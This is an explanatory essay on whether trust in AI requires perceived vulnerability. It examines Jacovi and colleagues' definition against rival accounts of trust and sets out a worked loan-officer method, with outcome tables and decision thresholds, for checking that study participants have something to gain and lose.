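# Vulnerability as a precondition for trust in AI: how to check that a user has something to gain and something to lose

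## What trust, risk and vulnerability mean

Trust in AI is the attitude of a person who lets something they care about depend on an AI system because they expect it to do its job. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study it mostly for practical reasons, since people can follow a system into its errors if they trust it too much, or lose its help if they trust it too little. Much of the recent work concerns explainable AI (XAI), the methods that show people how or why an AI system reached its output. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) notes that many researchers in that field assume explanations raise users' trust.

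To test that assumption, a researcher must distinguish trust from things that look like it. Suppose a loan officer approves a loan because an AI system gave the applicant a high credit score. If the score is wrong, the applicant may default, and the officer will have to answer for it. A volunteer in a study sees the same applicant's score and rates how much he trusts it on a seven-point scale. He receives a flat fee regardless of his answer or what happens to the loan. The two may hold the same opinion of the system's accuracy, but do they both trust it?

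By the definition in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021), only the officer can trust the system, not the volunteer. The researchers use the credit score as an example of a risk. They object to experiments like the volunteer's, in which people just report whether they trust a model on some trivial task. They think these experiments measure neither trust nor trustworthiness.

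### The definition piece by piece

Under this definition, a human, H, trusts an AI model, M, with respect to a contract, C, if H perceives that M is trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to M's actions.

H is an individual, so the officer qualifies and the bank does not, although the authors think parts of their account would also apply to organisations. M is any automation to which the user attributes intent, rightly or wrongly. People tend to attribute intent to AI systems.

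The contract is the behaviour, stated or implied, that H counts on M to keep to. Jacovi and colleagues take the idea from the philosophers Hawley and Tallant, and motivate it with a puzzle about a model that sorts cases into two classes and is right half the time. Because the model does no better than guessing, it seems obvious that nobody should trust it to be correct. Yet if a credit model like this is right more often for some groups of applicants than for others, and an explanation makes that pattern visible, the officer has some idea which scores to act on, even though the model is no more accurate than before. Trusting a model to be correct therefore means something narrower than trusting its overall performance, and it requires the user to have access to the patterns that separate the model's correct cases from its incorrect ones.

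Correctness is only one possible contract. The paper takes others from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, including privacy, robustness, transparency and non-discrimination. A loan officer might trust a model to predict defaults but not to treat applicants equally. She might also trust it on salaried applicants, who make up most of the training data, but not on unusual cases. The paper therefore argues that anyone who discusses trust in an AI should make the contract explicit, because "Do you trust this system?" doesn't specify what the system is supposed to do.

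The next piece is H's perception that M can keep to C. This is a belief, and it may be false.

Trust also requires the trustor to accept vulnerability. Jacovi and colleagues define a risk as an event that the trustor does not want, that would result from dealing with the trustee, and that is possible but not certain. Accepting vulnerability means recognizing that such an event would be bad and that it could happen. The volunteer can believe everything the officer believes about the score and still have no vulnerability to accept, because nothing the system does would be bad for him.

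Which actions are bad depends on who the trustor is. A score that is too generous can lead the officer to approve a loan that goes unpaid, while one that is too harsh can get the applicant refused a loan he deserved or charged a higher interest rate on it. In the paper, the applicant can also be a trustor, provided he has some choice about whether to use the AI.

Trust also depends on whether the trustor perceives the risk. Exposure is the loss a person could suffer through the AI's actions, whether or not they see it, and vulnerability is exposure as the person perceives it. An officer who believes the scores are infallible is exposed but does not feel vulnerable. Under the definition, she does not trust the system, however readily she acts on it, because "trust does not exist if H does not perceive risk". This is slightly odd, since in ordinary speech we would probably say she trusts it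 completely.

### "Possible" and "realistic"

Jacovi and colleagues end their paper with a list of takeaways, and the first tells researchers to assess risk before they assess trust. They should verify two things:

1. that the user "considers some of the actions of the AI as unfavorable to them";
2. that the user "considers both the favorable and unfavorable outcomes as realistic".

These are the first and the second condition. A vulnerability check is a procedure that verifies both before anyone measures trust.

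The wording differs from that of an earlier passage in the same paper, which requires only that the trustor see the bad event as undesirable and "possible". That passage adds that the loan officer must understand that the score could "theoretically" be wrong. Almost anyone would accept this about almost any machine. An officer who thinks a wrong score is extremely unlikely meets the earlier requirement, but it is hard to see how she could meet the later one.

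The other change is that the takeaway mentions the favourable outcome. The authors had already left room for one by defining a risk as something that might *not* happen, but "realistic" is again the stronger word. An officer who is sure that the scores are worthless sees no realistic prospect of a good result from following them, so the second condition also fails in her case. The authors do not explain the change in wording or attach a probability to either word. Since they address the takeaway to people who design systems and studies, a vulnerability check has to follow the stricter wording.

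### Where risk stands in the older definitions

Researchers linked trust to risk decades before they studied trust in AI. In *Trust and suspicion*, Deutsch (1958) reported experiments on trust that he believed were the first of their kind. He wrote that he had checked half a dozen or more leading social psychology textbooks and found the word "trust" in none of their indexes. He defined trust roughly as follows: a person trusts that an event will happen if they expect it, act on that expectation, and see that they would lose more by being wrong than they would gain by being right.

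This definition makes risk part of trust and sets a minimum for it. The officer trusts in this sense only if a default would hurt her more than a repaid loan would help her. That condition is plausible enough for a lender, but it is demanding, and neither of the two later definitions most often used in studies of AI includes it.

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, a paper about people who work together, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party. They add that being vulnerable implies having something important to lose.

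They then distinguish being willing to take a risk from taking it. A person takes the risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. In this model, perceived risk excludes the trustor's opinion of the particular trustee. It includes factors such as the size of the loan and the state of the local economy. An officer whose trust in the scores never changes might therefore act on a score for a small car loan but not for a large mortgage.

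Mayer and colleagues write that the need for trust arises only in a risky situation. Their sentence "One does not need to risk anything in order to trust" may seem to include the volunteer, but it means that holding an attitude carries no risk and only acting on it does. They also cite Kee and Knox, who argued in 1970 that a proper study of trust needs meaningful incentives at stake and a trustor who is aware of the risk. These requirements are quite close to the two conditions.

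Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines such as autopilots. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a piece of automation, will help someone reach their goals in a situation that involves uncertainty and vulnerability. This places the risk in the circumstances, whereas Deutsch placed it in the act and its consequences, and Mayer and colleagues in what the trustor is willing to accept. For Lee and See, the question of trust arises only if the trustor depends on the agent for something related to their goals. Their definition does not specify whether the trustor has to notice the vulnerability. Read literally, it might cover the officer who thinks the scores are infallible, whom Jacovi and colleagues exclude.

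Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) surveyed 83 papers with experiments on trust in AI in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*. They draw three elements of trust from the theoretical literature (vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude) and conclude that the experimental protocols do not fully include them. In their list of definitions, in *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"*, nine papers use the definition from Lee and See (or from earlier work by Lee and Moray) and five use the one from Mayer and colleagues. Only one or two papers use each of the other definitions.

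### Trust and the words around it

Several nearby words do different jobs, although people often swap them. At the same bank they come apart like this:

| Term | Meaning | At the bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust | Believing that the AI can keep to the contract, and accepting vulnerability to its actions | The officer knows that a wrong score could hurt her, thinks the score sound, and is prepared to lend on it. |
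| Trustworthiness | The AI's capacity to keep to the contract, whatever anyone believes about it | The scores do tell good borrowers from bad ones, even if every officer ignores them. |
| Reliance | Acting on the AI's output, whatever one's attitude | The officer thinks little of the score and follows it because the bank's rules leave her no choice. |
| Confidence | A positive expectation where the person sees nothing at stake or considers no alternative | The officer has used the scores for years and it has never crossed her mind to do otherwise. |
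| Distrust | Refusing to be vulnerable because one believes the AI may not keep to the contract | The officer expects the score to mislead her about self-employed applicants and goes through their accounts by hand. |

Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, and their test is whether a change in the model's ability to keep the contract would change the person's trust. Suppose the officer trusts the credit model's scores because the interface looks expensive. Her trust is unwarranted, even if the scores are excellent, because it would stay the same if the model got worse and the interface didn't change. Checking trustworthiness, unlike trusting, involves no vulnerability, since an expert can audit the model without having anything to gain or lose from the result.

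"Reliance" has two easily confused uses. Jacovi and colleagues, following the philosopher Annette Baier, use the word only for automation to which the user attributes no intent. The standard example is a stool. We rely on it to hold our weight, and if it breaks we may be hurt but we do not feel betrayed. Jacovi and colleagues think "reliance" is the wrong word for AI systems because people treat these systems as if they had intentions.

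Most experimenters use "reliance" to mean behaviour. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as an action, in a sequence where beliefs feed into attitudes, attitudes into intentions, and intentions into actions. Visser and colleagues likewise describe reliance as a decision or action that takes the AI's recommendation into account. The behavioural sense is more useful for reading experiments because a researcher can observe whether the officer follows the score. Her behaviour is weak evidence of her attitude, though. She may follow the score because the bank's strict rules leave her no alternative, or she may trust the system but have no time to consult it.

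Mayer and colleagues take the distinction between trust and confidence from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In his example, a person who leaves home every morning without ever considering taking a weapon has confidence. Trust begins when someone sees that others could disappoint them and chooses to go ahead anyway. Visser and colleagues describe confidence more simply, as the absence of risk. On that reading, the volunteer with his flat fee can have confidence in the score but cannot trust it.

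A questionnaire will not necessarily reveal this. The trust scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, which *Supplementary Materials* reproduces, includes both "I am confident in the system" and "I can trust the system". One item mentions harmful outcomes, but agreement with it counts towards lower trust, and none of the twelve items is about whether the respondent would suffer the harm.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish distrust from a mere lack of trust. Distrust includes believing that the AI may break the contract and refusing to be vulnerable for that reason. It therefore requires a risk, just as trust does, so a volunteer with nothing at stake who rates the score one out of seven has not shown distrust in this sense either. Jacovi and colleagues consider distrust good when the AI's real shortcomings cause it. Lee and See, however, use "distrust" for trust that falls short of what the automation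 can do, which makes it a mistake by definition.

Researchers also disagree about whether trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale. Visser and colleagues favour treating them as two dimensions, so that a person can be high on both. For example, the officer uses the scores to make loans but also watches closely how those loans turn out. They concede that few researchers have tested the two-dimensional view empirically.

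## Why trust is said to need something at stake

Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the volunteer who receives a flat fee does not trust the credit model. He could reply that he uses the word differently, so the definition needs a reason behind it. Jacovi and colleagues base theirs on what trust is for. They draw on Robert Hoffman, who writes about how people come to trust machines and describes trusting as an attempt to anticipate the effects of behaviour under risk. Trust lets people work together although nobody can be certain what the others will do, and Jacovi and colleagues think trust in AI serves the same purpose.

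### The argument in steps

Written out in full, with one step that they leave unstated, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People trust in order to anticipate how another party's behaviour will affect them when they run a risk by dealing with it.
2. They run a risk only if some possible outcome would be bad for them and is neither certain nor ruled out.
3. So where no outcome is bad for the person, or none is in doubt, trust has nothing to anticipate.
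4. Where trust has nothing to anticipate, there is no trust.
5. So a trust rating that someone gives in such a situation records some other attitude.

"Anticipate" has to mean more than "predict" here. The volunteer can predict, perhaps well, which scores will turn out wrong, but he cannot anticipate consequences for himself because there are none. Jacovi and colleagues note that the risk also disappears if a user is already sure of the answer, because she does not depend on the AI and a wrong output does her no harm. For example, an officer who knows that an applicant went bankrupt last month will turn him down whatever his score.

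The argument depends on step 4, which moves from the purpose of trust, the subject of the earlier steps, to whether trust exists. The paper's only link between the two is the word "consequently". After stating the objective of trust, the researchers add that "consequently" there is no trust without perceived risk. That does not follow. A smoke alarm is for detecting fires, but many hang in houses that never burn. Jacovi and colleagues even allow that a user can trust a model and still be unable to anticipate what it will do. If trust can exist while failing at its purpose, it may also be able to exist when there is no risk and so no purpose for it to serve.

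One way to close the gap is to include vulnerability in the definition of trust. Many philosophers do this, and *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes some non-negligible vulnerability in its first approximation of trust. Step 4 is then true by definition, but this gives people who define trust differently no reason to accept it.

Other writers make weaker claims. Vereschak and colleagues write that without vulnerability there is no *need* for trust to emerge. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) note in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that the more evidence people have for their expectations, the less they need to trust. Both claims are plausible, but people can trust even when they don't need to.

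### A friend on an ordinary day

Suppose a woman has trusted the same friend for twenty years. On a day when the friend owes her nothing and isn't doing anything for her, it would be strange to say that her trust has lapsed and will start again when the friend next borrows her car.

Philosophers distinguish "A trusts B to do X" from plain "A trusts B". Jacovi and colleagues' account covers only the first kind, since they hold that all trust in AI concerns some contract. They also treat each interaction as a "clean slate" and leave existing trust to future work. So they set aside the example of the friend without answering the objection.

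The best answer is that standing trust is a disposition. A glass in a cupboard is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, trusting a friend when nothing is at stake is partly a matter of what one would do if something important depended on her. If the woman would never lend her friend anything or tell her anything private, we would doubt that she trusted her. Risk is still part of the explanation of what trust is, but it no longer has to be present whenever trust is, so step 4 must be given up.

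It is also unclear how anyone could tell that the disposition is there. With the friend, there are twenty years of evidence. If someone asks the loan officer at home on a Sunday whether she trusts the credit model, she can truthfully say yes, and she has evidence for her answer because she has acted on several hundred of its scores at work. The volunteer first saw the model ten minutes ago. His rating of six out of seven may accurately predict how he would behave in her job, but neither he nor the researcher has had a chance to find out.

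### Trust that has stopped asking

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust that seems to rule out thinking about the risk. To trust something in this sense is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. He analyses this attitude as a disposition to accept immediately that the thing will do its job, together with a disposition to deflect questions about that acceptance. Strong reasons can still overcome this resistance, but ordinary doubts don't. Someone who merely hasn't thought about the matter lacks the resistance and so, for Nguyen, neither trusts nor distrusts.

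Nguyen's main examples come from rock climbing. A novice halfway up a wall can't stop worrying about her rope. Nguyen thinks she relies on it but does not yet fully trust it. An experienced climber does, and her trust shows in how she climbs without thinking about the rope. If trust required people to have the danger in mind, the frightened novice would meet the requirement and the expert would not, which seems backwards.

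Nguyen also recounts a car accident in which another driver hit him head-on. Afterwards he thought no worse of the average driver and relied on other drivers just as much. But once he was aware of the risk, he could no longer stop questioning them, which he describes as losing his trust.

*Hinge trust* (2025) takes a similar idea further. Drawing on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, it describes the most basic form of trust as a stance towards our senses, our surroundings and other people that comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. This kind of trust can't depend on judging that some outcome is realistic, because people need the trust to make such judgements. This matters less for studies of AI, because someone who meets a credit model for the first time already has the basic trust they need to form beliefs about it.

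Nguyen does not claim that unquestioning trust is the only kind, so a defender of the precondition could say that it applies to the other kinds. But Nguyen applies his account to search engines and smartphones, and if regular users of AI systems trust in his sense, the precondition would leave out the people whose trust matters most.

A better answer comes from Nguyen's distinction between general and particular questions. He imagines Esi, who studies how memory fails and accepts that her own is fallible. She still acts on what she remembers about breakfast or a doctor's appointment without questioning it, so she trusts her memory. Similarly, a loan officer can know that credit models misjudge some applicants and still accept each score without questioning it. If "regards the bad outcome as realistic" means that she would say so if someone asked her about the scores in general, she meets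 the second condition while trusting in Nguyen's sense. The two accounts conflict only if she must think about the danger with every applicant, and nothing in steps 1 to 3 requires that. Asking her the question need not destroy her trust either, since Nguyen holds that the disposition survives occasional disturbance.

This still excludes some people who trust. One of Nguyen's paradigm cases is his toddler, who eats whatever his father hands him. The toddler has no idea that the food could be bad, so he cannot meet the second condition on any reading. Adults who have never wondered whether a computer could be wrong are in much the same position. Nguyen thinks unquestioning trust leaves people "exquisitely vulnerable", by which he means open to harm, whether or not they perceive it. He therefore agrees with Jacovi and colleagues that people who trust have something to lose, but disagrees with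 them about whether those people have to know it.

### Reliance without monitoring

Ferrario and Loi treat trust as reliance without monitoring. If they are right, a researcher testing whether the officer trusts the credit model should look at whether she uses its scores without checking them. It would not matter whether she has ever imagined a borrower defaulting. The volunteer could then trust the model too, since he accepts its scores and never opens the applicants' files.

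This view has some merit. Nguyen also describes trust as lowering the barriers of monitoring and checking. Mayer and colleagues' definition is less strict about checking, since an officer who could check the scores, or even checks some of them, might still be willing to be vulnerable in their sense.

The trouble is that people have many reasons not to check. Suppose that checking an applicant's accounts by hand costs the officer an hour, which she values at £30, and that a bad loan would cost her £3,000 in lost bonus. To keep things simple, assume that a check always catches a wrong score, that every wrong score would otherwise lead to a bad loan, and that she cares only about the money. If *p* is the probability she gives to a wrong score, *L* her loss and *c* the cost of checking, then checking is worthwhile when

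*p* × *L* > *c*.

With these figures, checking is worthwhile whenever she thinks the chance of a wrong score is above 1%. If she doesn't check, a researcher can infer that she puts the chance at 1% or less.

For the volunteer, *L* is zero, so checking is never worth his while, even if he thinks nine scores in ten are wrong. We therefore can't infer what he thinks of the model from his failure to check. Real people don't calculate like this, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Even if trust is simply reliance without monitoring, not monitoring is good evidence of a trusting attitude only when the person had some reason to monitor. Ferrario and Loi's view may remove risk from the definition of trust, but a researcher still needs risk to interpret what people do.

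### Whether machines can be trusted at all

Some philosophers think only people, and perhaps groups of people, can be trusted. Nguyen traces this view to Annette Baier and illustrates it with a lecturer who notices that someone walks past his door every day at five to twelve and starts using this as his signal to leave for class. If the person doesn't appear one day, the lecturer may be disappointed, but he has no grounds for complaint. If the person had promised to knock and didn't, he would feel betrayed. For Baier, the possibility of betrayal is a sign of trust, and without it there is only reliance. Katherine Hawley explains the difference by saying that to trust someone is to believe they have made a commitment and to rely on them to fulfil it.

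A credit model has made no promises and has no goodwill toward anyone. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) report that some philosophers call trust in AI "conceptual nonsense" for this reason. Manzini and colleagues report the related charge that trust in AI is a "category error".

This objection is especially awkward for Jacovi and colleagues because they take the idea of a contract partly from Hawley. In her account, the trusted party is also the one that made the commitment. Jacovi and colleagues, however, say that the user trusts the model while the developer is obliged to keep the contract. They also classify trust in a model that rests on trust in its developer as interpersonal trust by proxy, and leave it out of their account. If the credit model breaks its contract, it isn't clear who has betrayed the officer.

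Defenders of trust in AI have several answers. One, described by Manzini and colleagues, is that people trust AI in a derived sense, by trusting the people who built or tested it. Nguyen doubts that this covers every case. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what condition that rope is in after years of use, and she can't learn this from the manufacturer's good intentions. He also points out that the makers of machine-learning systems often don't understand how those systems work.

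Nguyen thinks people can feel betrayed by a machine that has no motives if they have built it into their own thinking and acting, much as they can feel betrayed by a failing memory. He would be annoyed if a bookshelf collapsed, but he would react much more sharply if his car's steering failed, because he had come to treat the car almost as a part of himself.

Everett and colleagues argue that even if AI cannot take part in a relationship of trust, people may still treat it as though it can. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This doesn't refute the philosophers, who can reply that the participants were confused, but psychologists can study the attitude without deciding whether it is a mistake.

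Manzini and colleagues add that AI systems are often too unpredictable for "reliance", if reliance means counting on something to behave with law-like regularity. They suggest that this uncertainty is enough for the concept of trust to apply, but uncertainty alone doesn't seem to be enough. The weather is also unpredictable, and Nguyen observes that farmers rely on it without feeling betrayed when it fails them.

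Even if the philosophers who deny trust in machines are right, and neither the officer nor the volunteer trusts the credit model, the volunteer's rating still doesn't measure trust. Researchers would have to ask about reliance instead, but their studies would still need stakes, because they would want to know whether people depend on the system when they could lose something if it makes a mistake.

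### Realistic but unlikely

Someone who trusts an AI is supposed to see that it could let them down and also to believe that it probably won't. Vereschak and colleagues illustrate both conditions with a seriously ill patient whose doctor proposes a treatment. The patient is vulnerable because the treatment might fail or have severe side effects. Yet the researchers write that trust can form only when a person thinks the bad outcomes "do not exist or are very unlikely". Believing that bad outcomes are very unlikely is compatible with the vulnerability precondition, but believing that they do not exist contradicts it, because a patient who believes that sees no risk.

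Suppose a patient faces an operation with a one-in-fifty chance of a serious complication. She arranges for her sister to look after the children in case something goes wrong, but she still expects to be home by Friday. Both are reasonable, because a one-in-fifty risk can be "realistic", meaning probable enough to take seriously, and also "unlikely", meaning fairly improbable. Whoever carries out the vulnerability check has to decide how low the probability can be before a risk no longer counts as realistic.

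The two beliefs can also be about different things. Mayer and colleagues separate the risk in a situation from the trustor's opinion of the particular trustee. The officer can think that many borrowers default and that credit models make mistakes, while thinking that *this* model is a good one. Most competent professionals probably regard their tools this way, and for them there is little real conflict between the two beliefs.

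The same problem returns as trust grows. Each time a score proves right, the officer may lower her estimate of the chance that the next one is wrong. Eventually she no longer considers a wrong score realistic, and the strict wording stops counting her as trusting the system just when she trusts it completely. A different limit would only change when this happens. A researcher who excludes everyone below the limit may therefore exclude the participants who think most highly of the system.

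The phrase "realistic but unlikely" also fits badly when a person has no idea of the odds. Vereschak and colleagues distinguish a treatment with a known 30% chance of full recovery from one whose chances nobody can estimate, and they count both as situations of vulnerability. Someone trying a new AI system may agree that it could harm her, have no opinion about how likely that is, and go ahead because a colleague recommended it. She may not have a belief about whether the harm is unlikely until someone asks her, and she may then make up an answer.

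A more basic doubt is whether people hold the two beliefs together at all. In *Trust in the face of uncertainty*, the sociologist Morten Frederiksen interviewed people about their trust in others. He concluded that trust and risk are more accurately seen as different ways of perceiving the social world and managing uncertainty than as elements of a single decision. He introduces the term "risk compartmentalisation" for the ways people contain a risk so that they can keep trusting. If this is right, the officer is not weighing probabilities while she trusts, and when she starts to weigh them she has partly stopped trusting.

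His study was about trust between people, so it offers only suggestive evidence about trust in AI. But it fits Nguyen's story of the car accident, in which trust was lost although the estimate did not change. It also gives researchers a reason for caution, because asking participants to estimate the chance of an error may change the frame of mind the researchers want to measure.

### The person who never considers that things could go wrong

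Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, would say that someone who doesn't think about the risk has confidence, and he regards this attitude as the normal case. People expect that politicians will try to avoid war and that cars won't suddenly leave the road and hit them. They disregard the possibility of disappointment because disappointment is rare and because they don't know what else to do.

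Luhmann distinguishes trust from confidence by whether a person has a choice. Someone can decline to buy a used car or to leave a babysitter alone in the flat, although they then go without the car or the evening out. The distinction doesn't depend on how likely a bad outcome is. A parent may think the babysitter is far less likely to fail than politicians are, but only relying on the babysitter is a matter of trust, because the parent could have stayed at home. Luhmann thinks disappointment also feels different in the two cases. Confident people blame something outside themselves, whereas people who trusted have to consider their own part and may regret their choice.

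Confidence can turn into trust when people discover that they have an alternative. Luhmann suggests that elections turn political confidence into trust to some extent, and that trust turns back into confidence when voters decide that their ballots make no difference. At the bank, the change might come when the manager tells the officers they may override the scores. The model is as accurate as before, and the officer's opinion of it may be the same, but she now chooses whether to follow a score.

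Theorists would disagree about what to call the attitude of an officer who has never considered that a score might be wrong and would brush the question aside. Nguyen would call it trust, Luhmann would call it confidence, and Jacovi and colleagues would say only that it is not trust. They could agree on every fact about her, so it is hard to imagine an experiment that would settle the disagreement. Luhmann himself says a visit to the doctor can be seen as unavoidable confidence in the medical system or as a risky choice, and that this is largely a matter of definition.

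However, his contrast shows that the two conditions leave out choice. Suppose an officer dreads wrong scores and thinks them quite realistic, but the bank's rules require her to follow the scores. She meets both conditions, yet Luhmann would not say that she trusts the model. Jacovi and colleagues do say that a trustor *accepts* vulnerability, which suggests some kind of choice, but their instruction to verify the two conditions doesn't mention it, so this officer would pass a vulnerability check that followed the instruction exactly.

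### What survives

The claim that trust requires perceived risk is hard to defend against the examples of the friend and the toddler, except by reserving the word "trust" for other cases. It is easier to defend the claim that ratings from people with nothing at stake aren't enough evidence that they trust the AI, because people who trust it and people who only think it is accurate could give the same ratings. This second claim assumes only that trust, however defined, makes some difference to what people do when they have something to lose.

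Existing work on measurement partly supports this. Everett and colleagues note that trust questionnaires often ask both whether people trust a system and whether it is reliable. They think separating the two is difficult and perhaps not even desirable. A high score may therefore reflect an opinion about accuracy, which the volunteer can hold as easily as the officer can.

Everett and colleagues also review research in which people report trusting an AI system but don't use it, which may happen when they are anxious about the technology or think the risk is high. In one cross-cultural study, a preprint, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but changed their judgements to a similar extent after advice from either. None of this directly tests whether trust needs something at stake, because Everett and colleagues don't describe these studies as comparing people who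 had something at stake with people who didn't. It does show that people can report either more or less trust than their behaviour suggests.

An experiment could also refute the claim about evidence, though it could not refute a definition. A researcher could ask people to rate a system when they have nothing at stake, and later let the same people use it with their own money. If the earlier ratings predicted who acted on the system's advice, ratings without stakes would be reasonable evidence of trust.

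This weaker claim doesn't justify saying, as Jacovi and colleagues would, that the volunteer lacks trust. We just can't tell from the experiment whether his rating reflects trust. That is still a serious problem for a paper that reports that explanations increased users' trust, since the explanations may only have improved the participants' opinion of the system's accuracy.

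## Listing the outcomes and checking that the user regards some as unfavourable

The first condition for measuring trust, and not just opinions about accuracy, is that participants would mind if the AI did certain things. To check this, the researcher lists what the AI might do and who would gain or lose by it, then asks users how they regard each outcome, since their view may be quite different from the researcher's.

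### Before making the list

The list depends on who the trustor is, how they will use the AI, which contract they trust it to keep, and what they would do without it. For the loan officer, the researcher might write:

- Trustor: an officer who decides on personal loans and whose bonus depends on whether borrowers repay.
- Use case: she sees the model's score with each application and decides whether to lend.
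- Contract: applicants with high scores will repay and applicants with low scores won't.
- Without the AI: she turns down applicants she is unsure about.

A researcher can easily identify the wrong person as the trustor. In 75 of the experiments that Vereschak and colleagues surveyed (almost 94%), the participant was the person using the system. But an error often harms someone else, such as a patient whose doctor consulted an AI about the diagnosis. If the researcher lists the patient's losses and then measures the doctor's trust, the list doesn't show that the doctor had anything to lose.

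Jacovi and colleagues point out that whether a user is vulnerable depends entirely on the use case, which may differ from the task the developers trained the model for. One of their examples is a model that sorts medical samples into classes. A scientist might use it to find correlations worth investigating, even if it sorts the samples badly. A wrong class would then do her little harm, but a spurious correlation could waste a year of her work. For a doctor who uses the class to choose treatments, the unfavourable outcome is a wrong class.

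The researcher also needs to know what the user would do without the AI, because the user gains or loses from the AI only relative to what would have happened otherwise.

### The outcome table

Suppose a repaid loan adds £300 to the officer's bonus, a default takes £2,700 off it, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. These figures are invented, but the researcher should find out the real ones where possible. If the officer follows the score, the outcomes for applicants she would otherwise have turned down are:

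| The score | The applicant | What the officer gains or loses | What the applicant gains or loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Would repay | Gains £300 | Gets a loan he can afford |
| High | Would default | Loses £2,700 | Gets the money, then a debt he can't pay |
| Low | Would repay | No change | Misses a loan he deserved, as he would have without the AI |
| Low | Would default | No change | Avoids a debt he couldn't pay, as he would have without the AI |

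The only bad row for the officer is the one where an applicant with a high score defaults. The low scores change nothing because she would have refused these applicants anyway.

Now suppose that without the AI she would have lent to them. High scores then change nothing. A correct low score saves her £2,700, and a wrong one costs her the £300 she would have earned. The officer, the model and the bonus scheme are the same, but the error that hurts her is now a score that is too low. A researcher who doesn't ask what the user would have done without the AI can therefore list the wrong error as the unfavourable one.

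If the officer refuses someone who would have repaid, she misses the £300 bonus, but she will probably never find out. Some officers will regard the missed bonus as a loss and others won't think about it, and the table can't show which view an officer takes.

### Whether the person depends on the AI

The researcher should cross out every row of the table where the officer would already know the answer, since a wrong score can't hurt her there. Jacovi and colleagues think users don't depend on the AI in many machine-learning datasets.

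The researchers illustrate this with ERASER, a collection of datasets for research on the interpretability of language models. They sorted the datasets by how much effort the task takes a person and how serious a bad outcome would be. They estimated effort by the average length of the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The shortest texts averaged 16 tokens. The longest averaged 4,761 and came from evidence inference, a task in which the reader uses a clinical trial report to work out whether a treatment had a significant effect. The researchers set the threshold for effort at around 774 tokens, or a few minutes of reading. They set the threshold for vulnerability to exclude tasks that exist only to test a model's grasp of language, such as commonsense questions. Only two or three of the datasets exceeded both thresholds.

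The time it takes to examine an input is a crude measure of how much a user depends on the AI. Most people can look at a photograph of a mole in a second but can't tell whether the mole is malignant. Jacovi and colleagues accept that difficulty isn't only a matter of time, and that even easy tasks may call for trust if the stakes are high.

A more direct test is to have participants answer and say how sure they are before they see the AI's recommendation. In Vereschak and colleagues' survey, 14 studies collected a decision before showing the recommendation, while 46 showed the recommendation straight away. If participants are nearly always sure of their own answers, the AI's errors have little chance to harm them. The test makes the study less realistic, since people rarely receive a recommendation after they have made up their minds. It can also miss people who are sure but wrong. An officer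 in that position could have used the AI's help, but she doesn't feel vulnerable because she doesn't see herself as depending on it.

### When it pays to follow the AI

The gains and losses in the table determine how accurate the AI has to be before following it is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right, *G* the gain from following it when it is right, and *L* the loss from following it when it is wrong. The person gets nothing if they don't follow it. On average, following the AI brings

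*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is more than nothing when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

The sociologist James Coleman used an equivalent rule for trust between people in *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). Deutsch's older requirement, that the person would lose more by being wrong than they would gain by being right, puts the probability threshold above one half.

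For the officer, *G* is £300 and *L* is £2,700, so the threshold is 2,700 / 3,000, or 0.9. She should act on a high score only if she thinks more than nine in ten applicants like this one will repay.

Suppose she puts the figure at 0.95. Per loan, she then gains an average of 0.95 × £300 = £285 from good loans and loses an average of 0.05 × £2,700 = £135 on bad ones, for a net gain of £150. A check that caught every wrong score would save her £135 per loan, so she should pay no more than that for it. The hour with the applicant's accounts in the earlier example costs £30, so it would be worth paying for.

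The *p* in the formula is the chance that this particular high score is right, not the accuracy that the model's developer advertises. A model could be right about 95% of all applicants but only 80% of the borderline ones whom the officer would otherwise refuse. Lending to those borderline applicants would then lose her an average of £300 per loan (£540 in losses minus £240 in gains).

A model also has no single threshold. The officer who would otherwise lend to everyone on her list saves £2,700 if she follows a low score that is right and loses £300 if she follows one that is wrong, so her threshold for following low scores is 300 / 3,000, or 0.1. She should turn down an applicant if she thinks the chance of default is more than one in ten. She may therefore act on low scores from a model she thinks is poor, but not on high scores from a model she thinks is quite good.

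The applicant's table is different. Suppose the bank lets him choose between an automatic decision and a manual review, which costs £100 and always gives him the interest rate he deserves. If he chooses the automatic decision and the model scores him fairly, he saves the £100. If it scores him too harshly, he still saves the fee but pays £600 more in interest over the life of the loan, so he is £500 worse off. His threshold is 500 / 600, or about 0.83. He would probably be pleased with a score that is too generous, which is the officer's worst outcome, though he might regret it if he fell behind with the payments.

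| Trustor | *G* | *L* | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer acting on a high score | £300 | £2,700 | 0.9 |
| Applicant choosing the automatic decision | £100 | £500 | 0.83 |
| Volunteer with a flat fee | £0 | £0 | None |

For the volunteer, the formula gives zero divided by zero. The researcher can therefore learn as little about his opinion of the model from whether he follows the score as from whether he checks it.

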